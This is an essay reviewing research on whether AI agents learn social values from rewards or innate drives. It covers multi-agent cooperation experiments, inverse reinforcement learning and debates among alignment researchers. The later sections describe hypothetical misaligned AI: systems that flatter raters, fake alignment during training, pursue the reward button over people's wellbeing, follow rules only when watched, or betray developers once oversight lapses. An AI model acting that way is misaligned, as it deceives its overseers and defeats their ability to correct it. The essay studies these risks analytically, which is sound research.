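*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *a*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − *b*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

Here *r*ᵢ is what the player earns, and each sum runs over the other players *j*. The weight *a* sets the penalty for earning less than others, and *b* sets the penalty for earning more. Hughes and colleagues describe these penalties as simple models of envy and guilt.

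A small example shows what the guilt term does. Five players each hold 1 unit, which they can keep or put into a pot. The game doubles the pot and shares it equally among all five. If everyone contributes, the pot grows to 10 and each player ends with 2. A lone free-rider keeps 1 unit and gets a fifth of 8, ending with 2.6, while the others end with 1.6. Because the free-rider is ahead of all four others by 1, the guilt term subtracts *b* from the 2.6. Contributing is better if 2 is more than 2.6 − *b*, so *b* must exceed 0.6.

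That figure assumes that all the others contribute. With fewer contributors, a free-rider is ahead of fewer people, so the weight has to be larger:

| Other players who contribute | Earned by keeping the unit | Earned by contributing | Contributing is better if *b* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | no value is enough |

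So guilt can keep cooperation going in this game, but it gives no player a reason to contribute first. Envy makes contributing less attractive, because a contributor falls behind the free-riders. Envy can help only if players can punish those who are ahead.

The trained agents behaved much as the example would suggest. In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group were guilty, two came to do most of the cleaning. Guilt helped only when a large share of the group had it, and envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, because envious agents fined those who took too many apples. Each fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. Even one envious agent among five could protect the orchard, though the group lost many points to fines.

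Part of the benefit came from timing. The damage from stripping a patch appears long after the agent eats the apples, so the agent has trouble connecting the two. A penalty for getting ahead, or a fine from an envious neighbour, comes much sooner. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward signal, its benefit disappeared.

An innate sense of fairness may need more machinery than the one-line formula. The agents could see a running total of what every other agent had earned, but people can't directly observe each other's rewards. Byrnes's proposed circuit for sympathy reward is mostly an attempt to explain how a brain could estimate them. The formula leaves out this estimation, which may be the harder part to build.

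### Letting evolution choose the reward

Hughes's team wrote the social term by hand. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simulated evolution could produce one in the same two games. Each agent's extra reward came from a network with two hidden units and 14 adjustable numbers, which took the five players' recent rewards from the game as inputs. Agents learned from their total reward during their lives, and selection gradually changed the network's numbers.

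Whether evolved rewards helped depended on how selection operated. When each agent had its own reward network and met random partners, the evolved rewards made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Evolutionary theory predicts this, because an agent whose reward makes it clean the water also feeds free-riders, which then do better in selection.

Two changes solved the problem. The first matched cooperative agents with each other, so that free-riders mostly met free-riders. This did not help agents that had no social reward to evolve. The second gave all five players in a game the same reward network, and selection favoured the networks whose groups earned the most in total. These shared networks did about as well as the handwritten dislike of inequality, even with random partners.

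This supports the idea that evolution could produce a short social reward under suitable conditions. It gives weaker support to the idea that cooperation emerges by itself, because the researchers chose selection rules that favoured cooperation. The best rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need a more complicated reward. If the same is true of people, a single drive might not have been enough to solve all the social problems our ancestors faced.

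### Learning what the group punishes

An agent that likes others to succeed must still learn which rules its group follows. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a way to learn these rules from punishment. Whenever one agent had the chance to zap another, all the agents found out what the potential target had been doing and whether it was zapped. Each agent used these records to train a *classifier*, a network that predicted whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent then got a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted punishment and a penalty for zapping otherwise.

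In one game, the agents could plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so everyone benefited from planting the same one. Half the agents got double the reward for red berries, and the other half got double for green. With the classifier and the bonus, groups were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. The agents got no reward for other agents' welfare. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) compares the agents to self-driving cars that learn a new town's customs by noticing when other cars honk.

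But the norms weren't always good. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because a few agents happened to plant it early in training and the punishments reinforced the habit. Human groups get stuck with bad customs too, so this makes the model more realistic. The result also means that learning to enforce a norm is different from learning to care about how it affects people.

In a version of Cleanup, the mechanism's early gains faded unless the researchers stopped training the classifier after a while. This may be because once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no more examples of it being punished and forgets the rule. Agents also did worse when they learned only from punishments they had seen themselves.

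The bonus for punishing with the group was built in, and people may have something like it. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes describes experiments in which adults rated faces or pieces of music and then heard whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. Heyes uses this as evidence that people learn norms partly through general reinforcement learning. But adults have spent years among people who are nicer to those who agree with them, so the experiments can't show whether the liking for agreement is innate.

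### Why a pointless rule can help

People often benefit from rules whose purpose they don't know. In parts of Latin America, cooks add a handful of ash to maize because that is the tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a serious disease. Pellagra develops so slowly that a cook would have trouble discovering the connection.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) built a game in which eight agents at a time ate berries of 24 colours, each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps after an agent ate it, and from then on each berry was worth 1 point to that agent instead of 4. Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous colour.

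In a second version, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one looked a different colour to the others. An agent that punished an offender earned a net 15 points, and the offender lost 35. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20. The agents learned first to punish offenders and then to avoid the berry.

A third version added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. These agents ate less poison than those with only the useful rule, and they punished innocent agents less often. This is probably because two taboos produced more offenders early on, which gave the agents more chances to learn how to punish and what happens to those who break a taboo. The group's total earnings were higher only in the middle of training, however, because punishment reduced earnings and the second rule brought no direct benefit.

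The idea that silly rules can help a group goes back to *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed mathematically that groups with more of these rules can do better if the rules impose no burden. A rule about which hand to use, for example, gives people frequent chances to see whether their group still enforces its rules. This might help explain why children object so readily when a puppet plays a new game wrongly, since a general habit of enforcing rules could be useful even if many of the rules are arbitrary.

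Köster's game supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them. The experiment shows that reward-driven agents can learn to follow and enforce existing rules. It doesn't explain how such rules arise, or why anyone would punish an offender without being rewarded for it.

### Cooperation with no social reward

More recent work has produced cooperation without any of these additions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting now can make the other player defect later, but ordinary self-interested learners still tend to end up defecting. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) that agents could learn to cooperate in this game if their training took into account that the other agents were learning too.

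Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result with less special design. Their agents could remember all 100 rounds they played with a partner. Half their games were with another learning agent, and half were with a simple program that had randomly chosen habits, such as usually cooperating after both players had cooperated. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they learned to work it out and adjust during the game. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

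Weis and colleagues traced this to an unexpected cause, *extortion*. With the payoffs given earlier, suppose an agent cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates, but always defects after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates averages 1.8 points a round, and one that always defects soon gets only 1. A partner that adapts will therefore cooperate, even though the extorting agent gets more, averaging 3.4. When two agents that had learned to extort met, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training strengthened the effect until both mostly cooperated.

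Cooperation depended on the variety of partners. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that were told at the start who their partner was. Neither group needed to learn to adjust to an unknown partner, so neither became susceptible to this kind of pressure.

This is good evidence that a general learner with an entirely selfish reward can learn to cooperate if it meets the right mixture of partners. It fits Pope and Turner's emphasis on experience, since the agents had the same reward function whether they learned to cooperate or defect. But the agents cooperated because each could punish the other for defecting, so an agent trained this way would have no reason to be kind to somebody who couldn't retaliate.

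### Norms as learned patterns

All these agents follow norms because of rewards, whether from the game or from an added social term. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, instead explain human norms through *predictive pattern completion*. They model people as having something like a language model in the brain, which takes a situation and fills in what usually comes next. Someone arriving at a funeral lowers their voice because that completes a learned pattern, without first working out the consequences of speaking loudly.

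In this theory, a *convention* is a pattern that people repeat because others have done it before. A *sanction* is anything that expresses social approval or disapproval. A behaviour becomes a *norm* when many people, even strangers to each other, share a convention of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative. Some norms are explicit, like laws, while others are hard to put into words, like how close to stand to someone during a conversation.

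The theory accounts well for several familiar facts about appropriate behaviour: it depends on the setting, it is often arbitrary, people follow it automatically, and it changes over time. On this theory, people with different aims can also live together, because they need shared ways of settling conflicts more than shared goals. Leibo and colleagues don't claim to describe what humans are really like, and they want readers to judge the model by its usefulness.

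They contrast their approach with older ideas about AI. In a 2016 example, a cleaning robot had to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and researchers thought it would be hard to write a reward function that captured this common sense. A language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to someone. This point about knowledge is fair, but developers have since made much more use of rewards in training language models.

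The theory's account of how people learn values is close to Millidge's. Its sanctions, like praise in his account, can motivate only people who care about approval. The theory also depends on a culture that already contains the patterns. The first norms could have arisen as they did among Vinitsky's agents, which turned chance habits into norms by punishing departures from them, but those agents had a built-in reward for doing so.

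### How much social reward the agents needed

Whether reward alone produces cooperation depends on what counts as cooperation. Agents learned to cooperate without a social reward when working together directly increased each agent's own reward, as in Wolfpack, or when two players could punish each other over many rounds. In the games with more players and a shared resource, the successful groups had an extra reward, either for how others were doing or for punishing in line with the group. These extra rewards could be specified briefly, which fits Byrnes's view that a small set of innate social rewards can have large effects on a general learner.

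But the failures of selfish agents don't prove that such rewards are necessary. The agents had small networks, and each had been trained on only one game. Selfish agents had also failed repeatedly in the prisoner's dilemma, until researchers changed how the agents were trained and whom they played against. A similar change might yet work in Cleanup.

There is much less evidence that the behaviour carries over to new partners and settings. In the Gathering experiments, Leibo and colleagues paired peaceful agents, trained where apples were plentiful, with aggressive ones. The peaceful agents didn't fire back, so they never had the apples to themselves. Hughes's guilty agents were also easy to exploit. Weis and colleagues' agents could adjust to different partners, but only within one simple game. Nearly all the other tests used the game in which the agents had trained. These results don't show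 that the agents had anything as stable or general as a value.

Hughes and colleagues came closest to testing concern for someone who can't repay it. In a two-player game, one agent had all the apples and could press a button that sent the uneaten ones to the other. Selfish agents had no reason to press it and behaved accordingly. Agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often, although doing so could only reduce how many apples they ate. That result follows almost directly from their reward function, and the selfish agents had nothing like a child's social experience. A better test would train selfish agents with many partners in many games, then let them help one that could neither reward nor punish them. Pope and Turner's account suggests that some would help, while Byrnes would expect them not to.

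## Whether values can be inferred from behaviour, and from how much of it

In the simulated worlds, researchers knew each agent's reward function because they had written it. Nobody has such a record for a person, so a developer who wants an AI to learn human values might try to infer them from what people do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. In this work, "reward function" means a score for how much the person wants each outcome, so it represents an adult's values rather than the innate drives that helped to produce them.

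### Learning to drive by watching

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example. A competent driver balances speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and much else, but couldn't say exactly how much weight each one gets. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward in any situation *s* is a weighted sum:

*R*(*s*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₖ*φ*ₖ(*s*)

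Each *φ* is a feature that the programmer listed in advance, such as whether the car has just hit another car. The weights *w* are unknown. The program begins with a random way of driving. It then finds the weights that make the human's driving score furthest above its own, and trains a new driver to do well by those weights. It repeats both steps until no choice of weights gives the human more than a small lead over all the drivers it has trained. At least one of those drivers must then do nearly as well as the human by the human's own weights, whatever they are.

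One of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the program learned to imitate them all. When he avoided other cars and kept to the right, the program gave collisions a negative weight and favoured the right-hand lane. When he hit as many cars as possible, it gave collisions a positive weight.

The inference was correct, because he was trying to hit them. But the program would have made the same inference about a terrible driver who hated collisions. Later methods allow for random mistakes, but this helps only a little because many human mistakes are systematic.

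### One choice, three explanations

Suppose Nadia orders a salad when she could have had chips. She may want to be healthy and have chosen well, or she may want the tastiest meal and have misjudged what she will enjoy. She may even want to ruin her health but reliably pick whatever serves her aims worst. The last explanation is absurd, but it predicts the salad as well as the others do. Watching her for a year wouldn't show which explanation is right, because we could extend each one to cover every meal.

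In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They divide a person into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns what the person wants into what the person does. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. Their behaviour, *π*, is then

*π* = *p*(*R*)

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, *π*. For any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and always does *π*. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any set of values. An AI also can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

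Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong tested whether this would help, using description length as the measure of simplicity. They compared the sensible explanation of a person with some silly ones:

| Explanation of Nadia | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Health, tasty food, company and so on | Fairly well, with human biases |
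| Indifferent | Nothing | She does *π* whatever the reward |
| Obedient to habit | To do exactly what she does | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Reversed | The opposite of the sensible list | She makes the opposite of the sensible choice for any given aim |

Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The indifferent and obedient explanations are barely longer than that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

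The reversed explanation works by a double negative. Define the reversed planner, −*p*, as one that treats any reward function the way *p* would treat its opposite. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

The same choices can be explained by a person who picks the best option by their values, or by one who has the opposite values and picks the worst option by them. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because reversing the values adds only a minus sign and an instruction to pick the worst option is no longer than an instruction to pick the best. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer the first explanation.

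Mindermann and Armstrong proved these points. They also argued, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, and behaviour alone doesn't show which parts of it are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details.

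This part is less convincing. Nadia's behaviour comes from a brain, and if that brain contains something like wants and a way of pursuing them, the sensible explanation might also be the shortest one that generates her behaviour, even if it is very long. But this objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is only a couple of symbols longer.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such explanations to rival theories in physics that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory. But an AI that is supposed to give Nadia what she wants can't treat the explanations as interchangeable, because on one it should help her stay healthy and on the other it should make her ill.

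### Where the missing assumptions come from

People often agree when they interpret each other. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond a preference for simplicity and aren't learned from observation. This seems to support specialised machinery, and *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an essay that defends their result, makes the same connection. It proposes that evolution gave people "empathy machinery", which models other things as if they were human. On this account, the machinery makes the sensible explanation of Nadia seem obvious to us, and it led our ancestors to attribute the weather to angry gods. An AI without it could predict everybody's behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational.

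However, the theorem shows only that a learner needs *some* assumption, which could be short and needn't be innate. A child can also draw on her own experience as well as other people's behaviour. She knows, for example, what it is like to want a biscuit and drop it. If she assumes that other people are like her, she can make sense of a lot of what they do. That assumption might be innate, or it might arise because her brain uses the same concepts for her own feelings and other people's.

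Some of the details seem to be learned. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The evidence is therefore best for assumptions that people mostly share. How much of this agreement comes from genes is an open question, as it is for values themselves.

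One reader of the essay objected that preferences are facts about people, not just interpretations, since someone in agony really does dislike it. The reader compared preferences to temperature, since some things would still be hotter than others whether we gave hotter things higher or lower numbers. The reply was that an outside observer wouldn't find any particular preferences in us, and that our shared way of interpreting each other is good enough if we can give it to an AI.

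The reader has a point, because the theorem concerns behaviour alone. Someone who could examine Nadia's brain might see which experiences set off her innate circuits for pain. They would still have to assume that people generally want to avoid pain, but few would dispute that. If Byrnes could describe the human reward circuitry, his description would help rule out the reversed explanation, though it wouldn't list Nadia's adult values.

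Language models instead get the assumptions from their training text, which is full of people separating aims from mistakes, as in "she forgot", "he meant well" and "I wish I hadn't said that". A model that learns to predict such remarks also learns how people usually make this distinction, so developers needn't write all the assumptions down. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the model gets the assumptions from people who already have them.

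### Does it take 20 billion demonstrations?

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows exactly how the person would behave in every situation, so more data can't solve their problem. Once we assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want, we can ask how much data would be enough. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* gives a gloomy answer for complex values, based on a formula from Abbeel and Ng:

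*m* ≥ 2*k* / (*e*(1 − *g*))² × ln(2*k*/*d*)

- *m* is the number of demonstrations, each a complete run of behaviour.
- *k* is the number of features that the reward depends on.
- *g* is the discount factor. A reward *t* steps away counts for *g*ᵗ of its full value, so with *g* = 0.99 the learner looks roughly 100 steps ahead.
- *e* is how far the learner's total reward may fall short of the demonstrator's.
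- *d* is the accepted probability of missing that target.

With *e* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.05, the formula gives:

| | *k* = 10 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| *g* = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay treats the last figure as a minimum and says "we are doomed" if complex values need that many samples. It suggests that human values are learnable only because evolution limited motivation to a few channels, which would make *k* small. It expresses confidence in the direction of this argument but not in the numbers.

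The formula doesn't support the claim about complex values. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations are enough, but far fewer might also be enough. Showing that complex values are unlearnable would require a proof that no method could learn them from fewer demonstrations.

The gap was large in Abbeel and Ng's own experiments. They used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which held rewards. With *k* = 64, *g* = 0.99 and the same *e* and *d*, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations, but their program came close to the expert's performance after only a few. The comparison is rough because "close" was a looser standard than *e* = 0.1. That couldn't account for most of the difference, though, since even a shortfall of *e* = 10 would call for about 100,000 demonstrations.

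The value *e* = 0.1 also allows a shortfall of only 0.1% of the maximum total reward, which is much stricter than the 10% the essay describes. Abbeel and Ng cap the reward at 1 per step, so with *g* = 0.99 the total can reach 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. A tolerance of 10% means *e* = 10, which reduces the figures to about 2.1 million demonstrations for *k* = 1,000 and 12,000 for *k* = 10.

Learning from few demonstrations wouldn't show that values are easy to learn either. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learner will perform about as well as the demonstrator, but they note that it may never find the true reward function. Their program also has to be told at the start which features matter, such as collisions. For human values, most of the work may be learning to recognise the features, including what counts as a promise or an insult.

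### Few dimensions, long descriptions

The essay could still be right that people's preferences vary in only a few ways. It quotes two papers on preferences in AI models. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* uses a standard statistical method to rank directions in the data by how much the data vary along them. It examines the top 100 of 2,048 directions, and most of those that predicted people's preferences well were among the first 40. In *Alignment is Localized*, four directions reproduced nearly the whole effect of training a model on preferences, although they accounted for only about 15% of the total variance.

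These results suggest that a few directions account for much of the performance of existing models. They don't show that people care about only a few things, since the models had already learned a great deal before anybody looked for the directions. The essay proposes testing this more directly by asking people to choose between pairs of options and seeing when further answers stop improving predictions of their choices. It estimates that this would happen after roughly 150 comparisons if preferences have about ten dimensions.

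In the discussion after the essay, one reader offered emergent misalignment as further evidence. This is when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. A few directions in the network often control the change. The reader inferred that a model's understanding of morality takes up very little of the network.

Another reader objected that a direction can be simple while the concept it points to is not. A model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant", and a single number can record how active the concept is. An alien who had never heard of elephants would learn nothing from that number, because it is meaningful only to a network that already represents trunks, tusks and herds. Similarly, a direction for goodness may score actions on a scale whose full description is very long. *Dimension* counts the numbers needed to place something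 on scales a learner already has, while description length includes the information needed to build those scales.

The first reader accepted this but replied that the description still can't be enormous. Some models that represent goodness reasonably well have about 8 billion weights, which fit into 8 gigabytes at one byte each, and those weights also hold everything else the models have learned. The reader guessed that fewer than ten factors would explain most of the variation in people's judgments of how good various actions are. The size limit is sound, but too high to help much with the dispute about innateness. Eight gigabytes is more than ten times the capacity of the human genome, and values from an innate moral grammar or from a lifetime of experience could fit within it equally well.

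Finding a small number of dimensions wouldn't show what caused it either. The essay suggests a cause something like the channels from Byrnes's steering subsystem to the rest of the brain. One commenter doubted that any genetic bottleneck was needed, because effective learning algorithms favour simple solutions anyway.

The distinction matters more for how much data an AI needs. A learner that already has the right concepts can often learn from a few examples, just as five scoldings could favour one rule about a shelf over another when the child already understood both. Beren Millidge thinks that pretraining has already given language models good representations of human values, and that later training only has to give those values priority.

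That would greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but it wouldn't solve the problem of telling people's values from their errors. Suppose the people who rate a chatbot's answers reliably prefer flattery, but would be annoyed to find out that they do. The model probably has concepts of both honest advice and what pleases raters, and the ratings fit the second better. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only make the fit more precise.

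## Whether AI systems that know human values act on them

A chatbot that has learned both what honest advice is and what pleases its raters could end up acting on either. People can also know what others value without caring about it; swindlers often do. For an AI system, *knowing* a value means being able to predict which actions and outcomes people would approve of. Being *moved* by it means having a fairly stable disposition to choose them, even when nobody is checking or when something else would earn more reward. Researchers can test knowledge by asking questions, but to test motivation they have to watch what the system does, preferably in situations unlike those it trained on.

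### Attaching behaviour to a concept the model already has

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks whether ordinary AI methods might produce, without special effort, a system that pursues human values. He starts with a system that only learns to predict. In one sense, any accurate enough model of people contains their values. A simulation of every molecule in a village would include everything the villagers care about, but nobody could look up "kindness" in it. To make an AI pursue those values, developers would also need to know which part of the model represents them.

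Neural networks often make this easier, because many of them represent a concept such as "tree" with a single unit or a direction in the activity of a few units. Wentworth explains this with what he calls *natural abstractions*. The position of each cell in a tree has almost no predictable effect on anything far away, so a network can ignore it. The concept "tree" keeps the information that is still useful at a distance, such as what we can learn about other trees by looking at one. He thinks "human" is a concept of this kind, and human values are part of it in roughly the way branching patterns are part of "tree". He gave a 70% chance that systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

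The next stage is training on feedback in the form of human ratings, which are only a stand-in for what people want. If the ratings are very precise, the system can learn how people produce them, mistakes included. Wentworth hopes that noisy ratings would hide those details, so that the easiest way to score well might be to use the concept of human values that the system already has. This requires ratings that are accurate enough to pick out that concept but too noisy to reveal the rating process. He accepts that there may be no ratings that meet both conditions.

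Wentworth put the chance of success at this stage at 10–20%, assuming the first stage had worked. Multiplying by the 0.7 chance of the first stage succeeding gives 7–14%, in line with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. His long-term estimate was perhaps half that. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only appeared to do what people wanted. If such a system helped to design its successor, the successor might be even better at keeping up that appearance.

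The first stage now seems much more secure than the second, since language models have learned a lot about human morality from text. But such a model probably also knows how developers train chatbots, so noise may no longer hide the rating process from it. Sam Marks, an AI researcher, raised a related problem in the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Suppose a person presses a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with an answer. A model that understands both could come to value either the person's happiness or the button press. Both concepts are fairly simple for a model with broad knowledge of the world, so a preference for simple solutions might not favour happiness over the button press.

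In a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different reason for hope. Evolution could not have made our ancestors want inclusive fitness, because they had no concept of it, but a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are during pretraining, before developers start rewarding its conduct. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives, though he still expects its motives to be rather strange.

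### Whether the difficulty was ever about knowledge

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that language models should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger more optimistic. His essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, begins with a story by Yudkowsky about a machine that grants wishes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the machine might grant this by throwing her out. The man also wants her alive and unhurt, but hasn't said so. GPT-4 generally followed the intention behind a request and could say which outcomes were good or bad about as well as an ordinary person.

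Barnett is concerned with *specifying* human values in a form that people can use, a step between understanding them and caring about them. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them. If an AI understood what we want but lied about it or stayed silent, its understanding would be no use to us. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly, so developers could use a model like it to score outcomes and train another system to seek high scores.

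Barnett argues that Yudkowsky's institute had treated specification as a hard problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flood, and said the order had left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values shows mainly that an AI has to learn them, because nobody can write them all down.

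Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligent AI would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks forming accurate beliefs is straightforward in theory but shaping preferences is hard. Soares had written that most of the problem was aiming a powerful mind at anything at all. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early. But he said this would be a reason for optimism only if they had thought alignment was hard because AI was bad at language.

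Bensinger's main argument is that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with mistaken ideas about psychology will make bad predictions, and correcting the underlying fault will probably help it in other subjects too. But caring less about people needn't make it worse at astronomy or economics. Good reasoning can therefore lead an AI to complicated facts that nobody taught it. He thinks no similar process would lead it to complicated preferences, so complexity makes those preferences harder to instil.

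One reader answered that training can penalise bad conduct as well, since developers choose what to penalise, and that an AI that learns never to lie can later learn the exceptions in the same way. Bensinger replied that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well in training because it expected this to serve that goal. It would get the same scores as an AI with the intended values, so training couldn't distinguish between them.

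Barnett seems right that specification has turned out to be easier than the early stories suggested, although a model's moral verdict can still change with the wording of the question. His proposal would also put more pressure on those verdicts than an ordinary user does, because a powerful system trained to get high scores might find outcomes that the judge wrongly approves of, such as the tiny smiling faces in Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard. Bensinger's distinction explains why a model can learn more about human values without becoming equally motivated to act on them, but experiments are needed to show whether training usually produces an unrelated goal.

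Some of the disagreement was also about what "values" meant. Another reader pointed out that Barnett meant the values people express when asked, while Yudkowsky often meant what people would want if they knew and reflected much more. GPT-4 provides good evidence about the first but little about the second.

### "AI is easy to control"

Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on example, praise and punishment. These methods are crude, but most children grow up to share their culture's values fairly well. AI developers can inspect and change every weight, choose all of the system's inputs, and restore an earlier copy to repeat an experiment. Pope and Belrose also argue that a secret plan to harm people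 would be unlikely to survive training, because the learning algorithm would reuse that part of the network for something that improved performance.

Byrnes thinks the comparison with children combines two explanations of how they become kind. One is that innate drives make them want to fit in and imitate people they admire. The other is that parents and society make them kind through rewards and punishments. He favours the first in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He thinks crediting parents with their children's kindness as adults is nearly as odd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of ordinary parenting gives little reason to expect similar methods to work on a learner without those drives. The comparison with hearts is too strong, though, because unlike hearts, the values children learn vary between societies.

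Byrnes also rejects the argument that AI will be easy to control because human drives are simple. The ratings used to train a chatbot reflect adult preferences rather than innate drives, so the simplicity of the drives doesn't show that the ratings capture those preferences accurately. He says Pope and Belrose could still argue directly that the ratings are accurate, and that he might agree.

His other objection is that the essay is about systems trained like current language models, while he expects the most powerful AI to be more like a brain. Such a system would learn mainly from rewards, using a model of the world to plan and a second component to estimate how good each plan is. It would also keep changing its weights as it worked. People can learn without seeing or hearing anything new, for example by having an idea about physics while lying in bed, so controlling what a brain-like system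 perceives would give developers less control over what it learned. The results of an experiment on it might also be out of date as soon as it learned something new. And people can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, so a brain's learning algorithm doesn't reliably remove such desires.

Belrose denied that the argument depended on language models. Developers could stop a brain-like system's reasoning at any point, make it explain itself, or go back to an earlier copy. They could also let copies learn in different surroundings and study how the copies changed. These abilities would give developers real advantages over parents. But tests on copies can't cover everything a system might learn after its release, and its explanations would help only if they were honest.

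Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) argues that researchers can have all of a network's weights without understanding them. He thinks they could probably work out what goes on inside a network, but that progress is slow and the understanding may come too late. He also expects an AI to become good at predicting what people want while coming to care about different things itself.

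Pope and Belrose hope that each generation of controllable AI will help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks this works if each generation really shares its makers' aims. If developers instead only prevent an AI from doing serious harm while they use it, they can still get valuable work from it, but it might betray them once its tasks become too hard for people to check.

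Marks also questioned whether the social part of a human childhood would have the same effect on an AI. People grow up among others about as capable as themselves, and may come to value cooperation with humans for that reason. An AI that mostly dealt with other AIs might learn to value cooperation with them instead. So even if human kindness comes mainly from experience, the same kind of experience might not make an AI care about people.

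### Whom a brain-like AI would care about

If the innate social rewards matter as much as Byrnes thinks, what an AI learns to care about should depend on whether it has something like them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he accepts that language models, because they imitate people, show some of the behaviour that approval reward produces in people. He takes no position on whether this behaviour would last as the models became more powerful.

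Byrnes is much more pessimistic about agents that learn mainly from rewards. Suppose a programmer secretly watches a robot and presses a reward button whenever it follows a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to want to be *seen* following rules, rather than to take pride in following them, and to break them when it could do so unseen. Human approval reward also responds to a person's own thoughts, including thoughts about what their friends would say, whereas an ordinary reward function responds only to external events.

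Turner would question this because he thinks rewards strengthen the thoughts behind an action, and the robot might not have been thinking about the button. That could be true of a simple robot, but an AI that understood its own training would find it hard not to think about the button.

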